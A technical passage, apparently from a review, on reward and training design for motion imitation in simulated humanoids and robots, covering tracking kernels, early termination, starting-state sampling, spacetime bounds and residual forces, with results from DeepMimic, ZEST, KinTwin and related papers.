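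In the side-flip, the ADD policy learned to stand without flipping. In the roll, it lay down and got up again. Zhang and colleagues describe these behaviors as local optima. ADD's reward is also never negative and has the same form as the one Kostrikov and colleagues analyzed for survival bias, so a policy can keep collecting reward while avoiding the difficult part of a motion.

Engineers still make several choices that affect how much each error counts. In the simplified discriminator, measuring a distance in centimeters instead of meters makes its weight 100 times larger, unless the program rescales the inputs. The strength of the gradient penalty also varied, from 1 for most clips to 0.1 for climbing and 0.001 for the two-legged walker. On the walker, ADD had a normalized return of 0.691, compared with 0.705 for the hand-written product reward, a difference well within the variation between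 runs.

ADD can also train robots without a reference clip. For a robot dog, the vector had 12 entries, some with hand-set thresholds. The torque entry, for example, stayed at zero until the sum of the squared joint torques exceeded 500. The robot lifted its feet higher and took longer strides than one trained with a hand-tuned reward, but followed speed commands slightly less accurately.

### Weights matter less than widths

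Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that removing the weights from a tracking reward is not enough. They trained DeepMimic policies on the LAFAN1 motions with six combinations of weights and kernel constants.

Four of the six settings had identical weights and differed only in their constants. Of these four, two did well, one was accurate but slow to learn, and one tracked poorly by every measure. Two settings with identical constants but different weights both did well. In this small comparison, the constants had a larger effect than the weights.

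One setting gave all five terms the same weight and the same constant, k = 1. The body's position and the root's rotation were accurate, but the motion was visibly jittery. The terms still did not count equally, because k = 1 gives a very narrow kernel for joint speeds. If 12 joints are each off by 2 rad/s, the velocity score is practically zero, and a modest improvement barely changes it. With k = 0.01, which the two best-matched settings used, the same error scores 0.62, ignoring the extra weights that the formula gives individual joints.

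### Kernels that tighten as tracking improves

Xie, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KungfuBot*, adjust the kernel's width during training according to the policy's current tracking error. They developed the method to teach a Unitree G1 kung fu and dancing. *Agility Meets Stability* (2025), which builds on it, writes the score as

score = exp(−error / σ)

where σ is the tolerance. The steepness of this curve is (1/σ) × exp(−error/σ). For a given error, it is greatest when σ equals the error. The table shows how much the score rises when the policy reduces an error by 10%.

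| Current error | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.039 |

If the width σ shrinks in proportion to the error, each 10% reduction in error still raises the reward by 0.039. In *KungfuBot*'s comparison with fixed widths, the adaptive version was close to the best on every motion, while the results for each fixed width depended on the motion. The method mainly saves engineers from finding a suitable width for each clip.

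An adaptive tolerance may not stop a policy from neglecting a body part. If the policy holds an arm still, the arm's error stays large, and a tolerance σ that follows the error stays wide. When σ equals the error, the arm's score stays at 0.37 however large the error is. *Agility Meets Stability* keeps a separate tolerance for each clip and body part, so one part could keep a wide tolerance while the others tighten. ADD instead puts more weight on a part that is tracked poorly.

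*Make Tracking Easy* (2026) narrows σ linearly on a fixed schedule, so a neglected arm loses more of its score as training goes on. But if the arm's error is still 0.5 when σ reaches 0.05, the policy has lost nearly all of that score and gets almost no guidance on how to recover it, because reducing the error by 10% adds only 0.0001 to the score.

*General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* bases the weights on the reference motion rather than the policy's errors. Its method measures the horizontal distance between the reference's center of mass and its center of pressure, the point where the ground's support effectively acts. When this distance exceeds a threshold, the method reduces the scores for body, anchor and joint positions, deliberately letting the policy track them less closely.

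### Equal weights in body space

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives equal weight to four scores, one each for the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected links. Each score is an exponential kernel applied to the squared error averaged over those links.

The reward compares the positions and orientations of the robot's links rather than scoring joint angles directly, so the body's geometry affects how much each joint matters. If a foot is 0.8 m from the hip, a hip error of 0.1 rad moves it 8 cm. The same error at the ankle hardly moves the foot and mainly changes its orientation. The program also aligns the reference with the robot's current location and heading before comparing links, so drifting across the floor does not lower the position score. An optional term rewards the robot for staying at the right place in the room.

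With equal weights, a policy that ignores velocities can lose up to half of the tracking reward. An error in a single limb is penalized less. With 14 links in the average, a hand that is off by the full nominal error lowers the position score by only 7%. Liao and colleagues set the nominal errors by experiment and choose which links to include. If they left out a hand, the tracking scores would not directly reward its position.

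Policies trained with the same settings on 25 LAFAN1 recordings, most of them several minutes long, completed all of them in a second simulator. Tests on a real G1 covered 29 difficult clips, including cartwheels and spinning jumps. One set of equal weights therefore works for a wide range of motion. However, no other weights were tested, and training also concentrated on the parts of each recording where the robot failed most often.

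Some of the reward's scales can come from the motion data. *HuMBLE*, for example, scales each error to the clip. Designers then don't have to set a separate width for every quantity, but they still choose which quantities to include.

### Separate value functions

*Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaMimic, a method that adapts a single motion clip to new conditions, such as a longer jump. AdaMimic separates its tracking terms by timing. The policy earns a local reward at every step for matching the pose, and a global reward only at a few keyframes, such as takeoff and landing, for being in the right place.

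The algorithm evaluates a command by comparing the reward that follows with a value function's prediction. With one value function, errors in predicting a large, rare landing reward can obscure small improvements in pose. AdaMimic trains separate value functions for the global and local rewards, and weights the two groups at 1 and 0.5, respectively.

Separate value functions do not change which motion scores best, because the policy's objective is still a weighted sum. They may help a policy that is stuck in a local optimum, but not one that gains reward by neglecting a term.

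Huang and colleagues tested related versions in simulation. The full method also has adapters, small networks that adjust the clip's speed and correct the policy's commands.

| Version | Global error at keyframes | Local error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, global reward at keyframes | 94.8 mm | 30.3 mm | 86.8% |
| Full method, global reward at every frame | 115.0 mm | 36.2 mm | 88.0% |
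| No adapters, global reward at keyframes | 200.4 mm | 43.4 mm | 85.7% |
| DeepMimic with edited clips, global reward at every frame | 133.5 mm | 33.3 mm | 85.1% |

Sparse global rewards improved accuracy when the policy had adapters. Without adapters, the sparse version tracked worse than DeepMimic, even though it had separate value functions. None of the versions replaces the two value functions with one, so the effect of separating them is unknown.

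Engineers also choose the keyframes by hand. Between keyframes, the body can take a different path through the room without losing global reward. This lets the policy find a feasible way to make a longer jump, but a missing keyframe can leave part of the path unconstrained.

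## Where episodes start and when they end

A better reward formula cannot help a policy that never reaches the difficult part of a motion. Two training rules affect which parts it reaches. Reference state initialization starts each episode at a random frame of the reference clip. Early termination ends an episode when the body falls or strays too far from the clip. The starting frames determine what the policy practices, and early termination determines how much reward it loses when it fails, though neither rule changes the reward for a given pose.

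*Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2016) trained a two-dimensional biped, dog and raptor. Each episode started with a pose and velocity copied from a random point in the clip. If the trunk stayed on the ground for long, the episode ended and every later step earned zero. *DeepMimic* extended both rules to flips and kicks and measured how much each one contributes.

### Learning a backflip from the landing backward

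Suppose every episode starts with the body standing and lasts up to 20 seconds, or 600 steps. Standing still matches some of the backflip clip and earns, say, 0.5 per step, or 300 in total. An early attempt at the flip might earn 0.7 per step for one second and then end in a fall, for a total of 21. Training therefore makes the policy jump less often before it can learn to land.

Exploration is a second obstacle, because small random changes to a standing body's commands almost never produce a full rotation in midair.

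Reference state initialization helps with both problems. It starts some episodes with the body upside down and turning at the speed in the clip. The policy can't stand still from there, and landing well earns more reward than landing badly. As landings improve, the value function predicts more future reward from midair states. Takeoff commands that lead to those states then do better than expected, so training makes them more common.

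The clip thus provides information through the starting states as well as through the reward. Engineers can use this method freely in a simulator, where they can place the body in any pose at any speed, but they usually can't do that with a physical robot.

### What a fall costs

In *DeepMimic*, an episode ends when certain links, such as the torso or head, touch the ground, and the policy earns no reward after that. Suppose good motion earns 0.8 per step, a fallen body that still moves its joints as in the clip earns 0.37, and there are 30 steps per second. Staying up for one more second then adds 24 to the total with early termination, but only 13 without it, because the fallen body would have earned 11 anyway.

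Early termination also changes the training data. Without it, an undertrained policy that falls one second into a 20-second episode spends the remaining 95% on the ground. The networks then train mostly on states from which the body can rarely return to the intended motion.

Peng and colleagues trained policies with both rules and with each rule removed. They tested all the final policies from a fixed starting state with early termination turned off. The table gives the return, scaled so that 1 is the maximum possible.

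| Skill | Both rules | Fixed starting state | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Side-flip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin-kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Most of these figures come from a single training run, although the researchers saw consistent behavior when they repeated runs.

Without early termination, returns on the three acrobatic skills fell by more than half. Peng and colleagues describe characters that fall over and mime the motion while lying on the ground. This still earns pose and velocity scores, because a character on its back can bend its joints at the right time. Miming on the ground is a local optimum, since a successful backflip earns about twice as much.

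The policy learned to walk without either rule. A clumsy step probably earns much of the reward for a good one, so the policy can improve gradually when episodes start from standing.

### The hop that scored almost as well as a backflip

The policy that always started from the same state never learned to flip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, yet its return was 92% of the return for the policy trained with both rules.

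The gap is so small that the hop must have earned substantial reward even while the reference character was upside down, which is a weakness in the reward. The return is roughly the average reward per step, so the hop earned about 0.06 less per step than the flipping policy. If the hop had earned nothing while the reference character was in the air and had matched the flipping policy the rest of the time, this gap would correspond to a flight of only 0.14 seconds in the 1.75-second clip. A body can rise about 2 cm in that time, far too little for a flip.

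The formula suggests how, because it has no separate term for the orientation of the pelvis. If the pose score counts only the joints between links, an upright body that tucks its legs on time keeps its pose and velocity scores, which make up 0.75 of the maximum reward. It can lose only the 0.25 for hands, feet and center of mass. Losing all of that for a quarter of the clip would lower the average by about 0.06, which is close to the measured gap.

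The flip still scored higher, so the hop was a local optimum. But the margin is so narrow that the order would reverse if an engineer added a penalty for hard landings that lowered the flip's reward by 0.07 more per step than the hop's. An engineer who looked only at the return would also have little reason to suspect a problem, though a few seconds of video would show it.

On the spin-kick, the policy trained from a fixed starting state even scored 0.01 higher. That difference could easily be chance, and the test also began from a fixed state, which may have favored that policy.

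### Ending an episode on pose error

A rule based on ground contact cannot catch the hop, because the character never falls. It is also unsuitable for crawling or rolling, where the torso is supposed to touch the ground. Many tracking systems therefore end the episode when the pose differs too much from the current reference frame. For example, *ZEST* ends an episode after a large deviation or an excessive contact force. (Peng attributes a pose-error rule to *DeepMimic*, but the original paper describes only the contact rule.)

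If episodes ended when the pelvis's orientation error exceeded 40°, the hop would end the episode soon after takeoff. The policy would lose all the remaining reward instead of 0.06 per step, and an attempt that rotated a little further would last longer and earn more.

AMP could not use this rule against the front-flip that became a shuffle, because its policy is not synchronized with the clip. Measuring the distance to the closest frame would not help, because a standing body always matches the frames in which the reference character stands. Peng considers AMP more prone to local optima than tracking, especially for highly dynamic motion.

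A pose limit can itself encourage unwanted behavior. Once the body is within the limit, only the tracking reward favors a closer match, so the policy may settle just inside the limit if that makes balancing easier.

If the reward per step is negative, a policy can lose less reward by ending the episode early, as it could with Huang and colleagues' sprinting robot. A pose limit makes ending early easier, because the body may only have to move an arm too far instead of falling over. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the incentive to end early by replacing any negative total with zero. *ZEST* adds a constant survival reward of 1 per step to seven tracking terms worth up to 1 each. This discourages early endings, but it also rewards the policy for staying within the limits even when it tracks poorly.

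The training program also has to distinguish failures from time limits. If an episode stops after 20 seconds of good motion, treating the missing future reward as zero would score the ending as if the character had fallen. Peng's *MimicKit* labels the two endings differently, so it can apply a penalty after a failure and use the value function at a time limit to estimate the reward that would have followed.

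### Spacetime bounds

Termination limits can also do most of the work of imitation. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Exploring Motor Skills with Spacetime Bounds*, replaced the tracking reward with a reward of 1 for every step within a set of limits. If the body breaks any limit, it earns 0 and the episode ends. Their standard limits apply at every frame:

- the center of mass must be within 0.2 m of the reference along each axis
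- the pelvis and every joint must be within 0.7 rad (40°) of their reference orientations
- the hands and feet must be within 0.5 m of their reference positions, measured relative to the body

These limits are loose, but physics restricts how the body can get from one frame to the next. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a point that can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². The point has to pass through a wide gate on one side, then another on the opposite side, and return to its start after five seconds. The possible paths fill only a thin part of each gate. A cartwheel restricts the body even more, and the character learned one with limits on only its center of mass and the orientation of its pelvis.

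The table gives the millions of training samples each method needed before the character could perform a skill for 20 seconds without falling.

| Skill | Spacetime bounds | *DeepMimic* |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 4.1 | 23.8 |
| Run | 4.1 | 19.3 |
| Dance | 10.0 | 24.6 |
| Running jump | 11.0 | 24.1 |
| Roll | 12.3 | 23.0 |
| Cartwheel | 17.4 | 30.5 |
| Backflip | 41.2 | 31.2 |
| Jump | 41.6 | 25.7 |

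Training with the bounds was faster on six of the eight skills, but not all of this advantage comes from the reward. Ma and colleagues' controller sends the clip's joint angles to the joints, and the policy learns only corrections to them. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this design speeds up learning. Also, the criterion measures whether the character stays up, not how closely it follows the clip.

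A breakdancing comparison provides better evidence about the bounds themselves. The clip contains two jumps in which the dancer turns 360°. Policies trained with the bounds reproduced both jumps, with or without an added tracking reward. A policy with the same controller but only a tracking reward left out the difficult parts, and the original *DeepMimic* method failed completely.

Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can gain by sacrificing a difficult segment to survive longer. Suppose a turn lasts half a second, skipping it reduces the reward from 0.8 to 0.4 per step, and a failed turn ends the episode. If later rewards count 1% less per step, attempting the turn earns more than skipping it only if the body falls less than about 8% of the time. With the 5% discount that Ma and colleagues used, the break-even point rises to 58%. In both cases a reliable turn earns the most, but a policy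 early in training that nearly always falls earns more by skipping it. Under the bounds, skipping the turn also ends the episode, so attempting it risks little reward.

Any motion within the bounds earns the same reward, so the bounds do not stop a policy from neglecting smaller parts of the clip. The earlier walker with one motionless arm would earn the full reward, because its shoulder angle is never more than 0.4 rad from the clip's and its hand is never more than about 0.24 m out of place. The controller makes a motionless arm unlikely by commanding the clip's arm angles, but the reward does not discourage it.

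The results also depend on how much freedom the motion leaves. When Ma and colleagues loosened the bounds on walking, the gait became visibly more relaxed. Looser bounds hardly changed a cartwheel. Overly tight bounds made training fail.

The policy cannot make up for breaking a bound by earning more of another reward. Ma and colleagues tested this by mixing a tracking reward with a style reward, such as one for using less energy. Without bounds, equal weights produced no visible style, and a style weight of 0.8 made every skill fail. With bounds, the character learned a stylized version at every weight tested, although the tracking reward made the style slightly weaker.

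### Strict or loose limits

A policy early in training may need a strict limit to keep it near the clip, while a more skilled policy may need room to learn recoveries. In *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum*, Babadi, Naderi and Hämäläinen (2019) therefore ended an episode whenever the reward for a single step fell below a threshold, which they relaxed steadily from 0.75 to 0.5 during training.

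Babadi and colleagues compared the changing threshold with fixed thresholds of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and with no threshold, using five runs for each version. A four-legged wolf, an orc and a walking machine each learned to imitate a walking cycle that a planning program had generated. The changing threshold gave the highest average reward for the orc and the machine, for which the fixed threshold of 0.75 was unstable. For the wolf, the changing threshold and the fixed threshold of 0.75 did about equally well. The researchers suggest that changing the threshold matters less for a four-legged body because it rarely falls.

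The experiment covers only walking, and average reward is an imperfect measure here because stopping an episode early can remove bad steps from the average. A threshold on the total reward can also miss a neglected body part. The walker with the motionless arm earns about 0.8 for imitation, so it would still pass a threshold of 0.75.

*MuscleMimic* tested fixed limits on a much larger scale, with a simulated human driven by 416 muscles. Its main rule limits the average position error of 17 points on the body, measured relative to the pelvis. Li and colleagues chose relative positions because a body can drift from the recorded path while still moving correctly. A separate rule limits how far the pelvis may stray in the room.

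Li and colleagues trained policies on 972 clips of walking, turning and running. They then tested them on 108 new clips, using the same limits for every policy. The results are for policies after 2 billion training steps.

| Limit during training | Clips completed | Joint angle error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 66% | 8.6° |
| 0.5 m | 81% | 7.9° |
| 1 m | 90% | 6.0° |
| 10 m | 90% | 6.7° |

A limit of 10 m effectively turns off the rule for body shape, because no part of a person is that far from the pelvis. It still worked better than the strict limits, which fits *DeepMimic*'s finding that walking does not need early termination. The policy with the 0.25 m limit had not learned to turn quickly by the end of the test.

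Early in training, up to about 100 million steps, stricter limits had produced higher and steadier returns. Babadi and colleagues' schedule is designed to exploit this pattern, although Li and colleagues did not test a changing limit.

Li and colleagues found that stricter limits could help with difficult single clips by preventing the policy from skipping the hard part. For example, they tightened the limit on the pelvis to encourage the character to leave the ground in a vertical jump. They give no figures for this comparison, but the finding agrees with the results on flips and turns. A strict limit seems most useful when an easier motion earns nearly as much reward as the intended one.

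How the error is measured matters as much as the limit. If an episode ends when the average error over 17 points exceeds 0.5 m, one hand would have to be 8.5 m out of place to end it by itself. The rule can therefore catch a collapsed body but not a single arm that fails to follow the reference motion. Ma and colleagues set a separate limit for each joint, which can catch a large error in one limb.

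### Starting more often where the policy fails

Under uniform sampling, an episode is equally likely to start at any frame, whether easy or hard. In a 30-second clip with one difficult second, only about one episode in 30 starts in that second. Episodes that start earlier may end before reaching it.

Ma and colleagues divide the clip into segments and start episodes more often in those with low predicted future reward. They choose 20% of starts uniformly so that the policy keeps practicing every segment. Sampling starts this way greatly sped up learning of an Indian dance with several 360° turns. It also helped with a backflip, but made little difference to a walking turn.

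*ZEST* applies the idea to a library of motions. It cuts the clips into segments of up to four seconds and keeps a failure level for each. After an episode that began in a segment, the program updates that segment's level:

new level = 0.995 × old level + 0.005 × (1 − tracking score)

The tracking score is the sum of the joint-tracking rewards divided by the number of steps the episode could have lasted. Ending early therefore lowers the score even if tracking was good until then. The program chooses 85% of starts by failure level and spreads the other 15% evenly. With the paper's 15-motion library, which has about 50 segments, a segment with a failure level of 0.9 receives about 23 times as many failure-weighted starts as one with a level of 0.1.

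The researchers trained one policy for a simulated Atlas on all 15 motions and tested it 10,000 times on each. Partway through training, the sampler was concentrating on a cartwheel followed by a backflip and rarely picking a deep squat, the easiest motion. Without adaptive sampling, the success rate was lower after 10 hours of training. After 20 hours, several reduced versions of the method had come closer to the full one on average, but the full method was still more reliable on the hardest motions. The researchers also consider adaptive sampling crucial for the 30-second table-tennis routine they taught a real G1.

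The adaptive sampler depends on how well it measures failure. *ZEST* scores joint tracking, so a backflip policy that tucked its legs while hopping upright could score well. The termination rule prevents this by ending the episode, which lowers the score. Without a suitable termination rule, an adaptive sampler might reduce practice on the segment that the policy is skipping.

### Local optima and infeasible references

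Choosing different starting frames mainly helps a policy escape a local optimum by exposing it to better motion. If a bad motion earns the most reward from every starting frame, the policy will still learn it. Early termination can change which motion earns the most, because ending an episode early changes its total reward. For instance, if a penalty on hard landings made hopping earn more than flipping, a limit on the pelvis's orientation error could make flipping earn more again. A policy that neglects parts of the reference motion but stays within the limits still earns as much reward as before.

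If the reference is infeasible, both rules can waste training on it. A strict pose limit ends every episode that reaches the impossible frame, and an adaptive sampler then starts more episodes near it because of the repeated failures. Under *ZEST*'s settings, if one of 50 segments were impossible and always had a failure level of 1, while the others had 0.2, about 28% of episodes would start in it.

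A flawed clip can also provide bad starting states, such as a pose from which the body cannot avoid falling. Ma and colleagues therefore let the starting states change during training. Each segment's starting states come from the clip at first, but after every training round the program replaces them with states that the simulated body reached. The selection is meant to favor states with high expected reward, although the formula as printed favors those with low expected reward, apparently because of a sign error. In the breakdance, the new starting states moved well away from the clip around the sharp turns, and Ma and colleagues credit this change with making the turns learnable.

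Loose bounds also help with flawed clips. Ma and colleagues built two jogging references from a few hand-set poses, without ensuring that the motion between poses was physically possible. Policies trained with bounds learned to jog in a similar style, while policies trained only to track the references did not. The bounds let the body deviate from the impossible frames without losing reward, as long as a feasible motion existed nearby.

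## Residual root forces, assistive wrenches and infeasible references

If the body cannot hold a clip's main pose at all, loose bounds are not enough. Engineers can change the clip or add a force to the simulation that makes the pose possible. An added force may be enough for an animated character, but it also lets a policy earn tracking reward without learning to balance.

### The closest motion the body can perform

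Bora explains that when a reference is infeasible, the best policy performs whichever motion earns the most tracking reward among those the body can perform without falling, because falling brings a large penalty. This is the closest feasible motion to the reference as measured by the reward, so it depends on the reward's weights and kernel widths.

The feasible motion closest to the reference may have different contacts. A reward that compares joint angles barely changes if a foot rests on the floor instead of 2 cm above it, but the body then stands on two legs instead of one.

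This is why none of Bora's seven changes fixed the leg-lift clip. Each change affected the quantity it targeted, but a new reward term can only change which feasible motion counts as closest to the reference.

By a rough calculation, the 69 kg humanoid could lift the foot for a moment but not hold the pose. With the center of mass 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot, gravity tips the body sideways with a torque of about 143 N·m. If the center of mass is about 1 m above the ground, the offset doubles in roughly 0.4 seconds.

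Bora repaired the clip by tilting the supporting leg at the hip and turning the ankle the other way to keep the sole flat. Each degree of tilt moved the center of mass by 0.95 cm, so removing the whole offset would have taken 22°. Bora used 20°, which left an offset of 2 cm and stayed within the joint's limit of 27°.

However, repairing the clip was not enough to produce a good policy. A policy that had to discover the tilt from the reward held the joint at 1° to 3° instead of 20°. Playing the repaired clip through the joint controllers had shown that the lift was now possible, so this second failure was in learning, probably a local optimum. Bora solved it by adding the clip's joint angles to the policy's commands, as Ma and colleagues did with their spacetime bounds.

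The policy in *ZEST* also outputs corrections rather than complete joint commands. Switching it to complete commands reduced performance more than any other ablation in the paper.

Bora's center-of-mass check works for poses that a body holds or moves through slowly, but it would wrongly reject much of running, in which the center of mass is often outside the supporting foot. Playing back the clip is more informative for fast motions, although it can also fail on a feasible clip because nothing corrects the body's balance.

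When only a few moments of a clip are infeasible, a policy can depart from the clip briefly and then return to it. *ZEST* reports this with hand-animated clips. On the real Atlas, a handstand in which the robot turns its back had an average joint error of 4° and a maximum of 54°. The paper attributes such peaks to parts of the animation that the robot cannot perform.

Engineers can estimate how much error to expect by training a policy that receives the full reference pose at every step. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang and colleagues used such a policy as a benchmark for their final controller, which receives only a steering command. The average joint error was 0.033 rad for the benchmark and 0.055 rad for the final controller. The lack of a full reference pose can explain only the 0.022 rad difference, so the remaining 0.033 rad must have other causes, such as faults in the references.

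### Where the extra force enters

Yuan and Kitani (2020), in *Residual Force Control for Agile Human Behavior Imitation and Extended Motion Synthesis*, change the physics rather than the reference clip. They argue that a simulated humanoid is too simple a model of the human body, which has hundreds of bones and muscles, so it cannot perform some recorded motions. Their method lets the policy compensate by applying external forces to the humanoid.

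A simulator computes the body's acceleration from an equation of motion:

B(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + g(q) = [0, τ] + contact forces + residual forces

q contains the position and rotation of the root, followed by the joint angles. B describes the body's inertia, C the effects of its current motion, and g gravity. On the right, τ contains the joint torques. The 0 before it stands for six entries, three for forces on the root and three for torques, which are zero because no motor drives the root. Without the last term, only contact with the surroundings can therefore hold the body up.

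Yuan and Kitani tested two versions of the residual force:

- **Explicit version:** the policy chooses a force and a torque for each of several body parts, and the point on the part where they act. The simulator works out their effect on the root and every joint. An engineer has to decide which parts can receive a force.
- **Root version:** the policy chooses six numbers, η, which replace the zeros in the equation. The method needs no extra torques at the joints, because the joint controllers already supply those.

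The simulator still enforces contact, so the feet can't sink through the floor. But a body in the air no longer has to follow the path of a falling object. With enough force it can hover, turn faster or land wherever the character in the clip lands.

To discourage unnecessary force, Yuan and Kitani add a bonus for using little of it:

reward = imitation reward + 0.1 × exp(−k‖η‖²), with k = 1

The bonus is 0.1 when the policy uses no force and approaches zero as the force grows. The explicit version has a similar bonus, which also favors forces that act near the center of each body part.

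### Ballet, backflips and a missing chair

The main experiment used eight agile clips: three of ballet and one each of a backflip, cartwheel, jump kick, side-flip and handspring. Yuan and Kitani built the humanoid from one person's skeleton, but the clips came from several people, so differences in body proportions added to the mismatch. They trained *DeepMimic* and both versions of residual force control three times each on every clip.

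Both versions learned faster than *DeepMimic* on every clip and ended with a higher imitation reward, not counting the bonus for using little force. The published results are learning curves and videos. In the videos, the policies with residual forces perform the ballet moves, which *DeepMimic* fails to reproduce.

Yuan and Kitani conclude that the humanoid could not generate the forces that ballet requires. That is plausible, but a force that holds the body up also makes learning easier, so the comparison cannot rule out that training without it got stuck in a local optimum. *DeepMimic* had already learned the backflip, cartwheel and side-flip without such forces, though on a different humanoid, so the faster learning on those clips may have little to do with infeasible references.

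A second experiment suggests that residual forces matter less in everyday motion. A network predicted the next two seconds of a person's movement, and a policy with residual forces tracked the prediction. Removing the forces raised the average pose error by 4%, from 2.498 to 2.610. Keeping the forces but not adding the predicted joint angles to the policy's commands raised the error by 24%.

In the same experiment, characters learned to sit down without a chair in the simulation because the residual force held them up. Yuan and Kitani present this as an advantage, and it is one for animators who plan to add a chair later. A robot trained this way would fall on its back because it would have no residual force to support it.

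### When force costs less than balancing

The sitting character shows how a policy can exploit residual forces. The character tracks the clip accurately and earns a high imitation reward, but the policy has not learned a motion that works without the force. Training favors this result whenever the force raises the imitation reward by more than it lowers the bonus.

The table shows how much of the bonus a policy loses with k = 1 and a weight of 0.1. Yuan and Kitani multiply the policy's output by 100 to get the force. They do not specify whether the bonus uses the output before or after this scaling. The values in the table are for the output before scaling.

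| Force on the root | Reward lost per step |
|---|---|
| 10 N | 0.001 |
| 50 N | 0.022 |
| 100 N | 0.063 |
| 200 N | 0.098 |
| 700 N | 0.100 |

Suppose a body can land a cartwheel unaided only by ending up 10 cm to one side of the reference. With the weights that Yuan and Kitani used for acrobatic clips, having both hands and both feet 10 cm out of place lowers the reward by 0.09 per step, and the shifted center of mass lowers it by another 0.06. A 100 N force that keeps the body on the reference lowers the reward by 0.063, so the policy gains about 0.09 per step by using it.

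The penalty for any force is at most 0.1 per step. A force of about 700 N, enough to carry the whole weight of a 70 kg person, gets practically the same penalty as 200 N. A policy that already relies on such a large force gains almost nothing by reducing it to 600 N, so training does not push it toward standing on its own feet. If scaling came before the bonus, the penalty would reach its limit at an even smaller force.

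Force is even more worthwhile early in training, when the policy often falls without it. With a discount of 5% per step, a policy that earns an imitation reward of 0.9 per step earns a discounted total of 18 over a long clip. The penalty for using the strongest force at every step totals 2. Using the force therefore increases the expected total reward if it prevents an immediate fall that would otherwise happen more than about one time in nine.

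Very small forces also barely reduce the bonus, because it is flat near zero force. As with Bora's drifting robot, the best policy therefore uses a little force if it helps. If the benefit were 0.01 per 100 N, the optimal force would be about 5 N. A force that small hardly matters in a film, and a robot would probably cope without it.

A different penalty would change these incentives. A penalty on the squared force keeps growing with the force, so increasing an already large force still lowers the reward. A penalty proportional to the force's magnitude, like Bora's penalty on drift, can reduce small forces to zero. Neither penalty distinguishes a force the policy needs because the reference is infeasible from one it uses because balancing is harder to learn.

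*Perpetual Humanoid Control* (2023) criticizes residual forces for making the simulation less realistic. Luo, Cao and colleagues trained a controller on about ten thousand motion clips without any external stabilizing force. Their result suggests that a simulated humanoid can track most ordinary recorded motion without such help. For those motions, a policy that relies on a residual force is using it in place of control it could have learned.

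### Real forces that nobody recorded

Residual forces are easier to justify when a real outside force acted on the person. *KinTwin* uses 34 hours of movement from 467 people, most of whom have a movement impairment. Some leaned on canes or walkers, some had a therapist holding them, and some sat on chairs. The cameras recorded their movements but not these outside forces, and the simulation contains no canes, therapists or chairs.

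Without extra forces, a policy would have to change the movement to make it possible, for example by taking a wider step. *KinTwin* is meant to reproduce the patient's movement for clinical analysis, so such a correction would remove the very thing a clinician wants to examine. The policy therefore controls a six-dimensional force on the pelvis. The reward penalizes the square of this force, so large forces stay expensive. (The printed formula gives this term the opposite sign, but the text describes it as a penalty.)

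The table compares policies trained with and without the force, tested on people whose movements were not in the training data. The last three rows come from 79 trials on a walkway that detects footsteps.

| Measurement | With residual force | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the body collapsed | 3.8% | 61.2% |
| Horizontal pelvis error | 42 mm | 430 mm |
| Joint angle error | 0.65° | 1.49° |
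| Stride length error | 20 mm | 179 mm |
| Error in the time a foot lands | 80 ms | 185 ms |
| Error in the time a foot lifts off | 71 ms | 41 ms |

The policy without the force was still improving when training stopped, and nobody tuned its settings, so the table probably overstates the difference. *KinTwin* acknowledges that part of the force's benefit may come from easier learning. But some of the gap must remain, because without the force no policy can reproduce sitting on a chair that is missing from the simulation.

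The method failed in several trials of a person in a wheelchair, where the force did not reliably keep the body floating in a seated position. It also failed in three other trials, where a child leaned far forward on a walker and the simulated body tripped and stumbled.

*KinTwin* is meant partly to estimate how hard each leg pushes and how much torque each joint produces. If the policy exploits the residual force to carry part of the body's weight during ordinary walking, the legs carry less and these estimates are too low. The joint angles could still be accurate to within a degree.

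The walkway detects this fault poorly because it records when and where a foot lands but not how hard it pushes. *KinTwin* leaves a comparison with measured forces for later work. An engineer could still check the residual force in trials where a healthy person walks without support. It should be close to zero there, so any large value would show how much the policy relies on it unnecessarily.

### Reducing the force as the policy improves

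A robot has to work without a residual force. Yuan and Kitani suggested using the force only to warm up training, and several later methods do this by applying a wrench (a force and a torque together) and removing it before training ends.

In *ZEST*, a formula sets the wrench and the policy has no control over it. The program calculates what force and torque on the base would make it follow the clip. This includes the force needed to hold the body up against gravity, the reference's acceleration and a correction for errors in the base's motion. It then multiplies the result by a scale:

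scale = 1 − similarity / 0.8, limited to between 0 and 0.6

The similarity measures how well the policy has recently tracked the segment in which the episode starts. It is 1 minus the failure level that *ZEST* also uses to choose starting frames.

| Similarity | Scale of the wrench |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 or more | 0 |

The upper limit of 0.6 keeps the wrench from supporting Atlas's full weight. The robot weighs about 100 kg (980 N), so when it stands still, the wrench supports at most 590 N and the legs have to support the rest.

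This arrangement removes the trade that makes residual forces exploitable, because the policy cannot choose more force. The scale stays fixed during an episode, so moving badly does not bring a larger share of help. Only the critic receives direct information about the wrench.

Without the wrench, the policy for 15 motions needed about 20 hours to reach the performance that the full method reached in 10. The wrench helped most with motions in which the body turns over, such as a cartwheel followed by a backflip, while simple motions needed little or none. Since the policy without the wrench also learned the motions eventually, the wrench mainly sped up exploration and did not make infeasible references feasible.

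If a segment is infeasible, the wrench may never disappear. A policy whose similarity stays at 0.6 keeps receiving a quarter of the full wrench in episodes that start in that segment, and it may learn a motion that works only with that help. A scale above zero at the end of training is a warning sign that either the body cannot perform the segment or the policy has not learned it.

### A learned helper with shrinking limits

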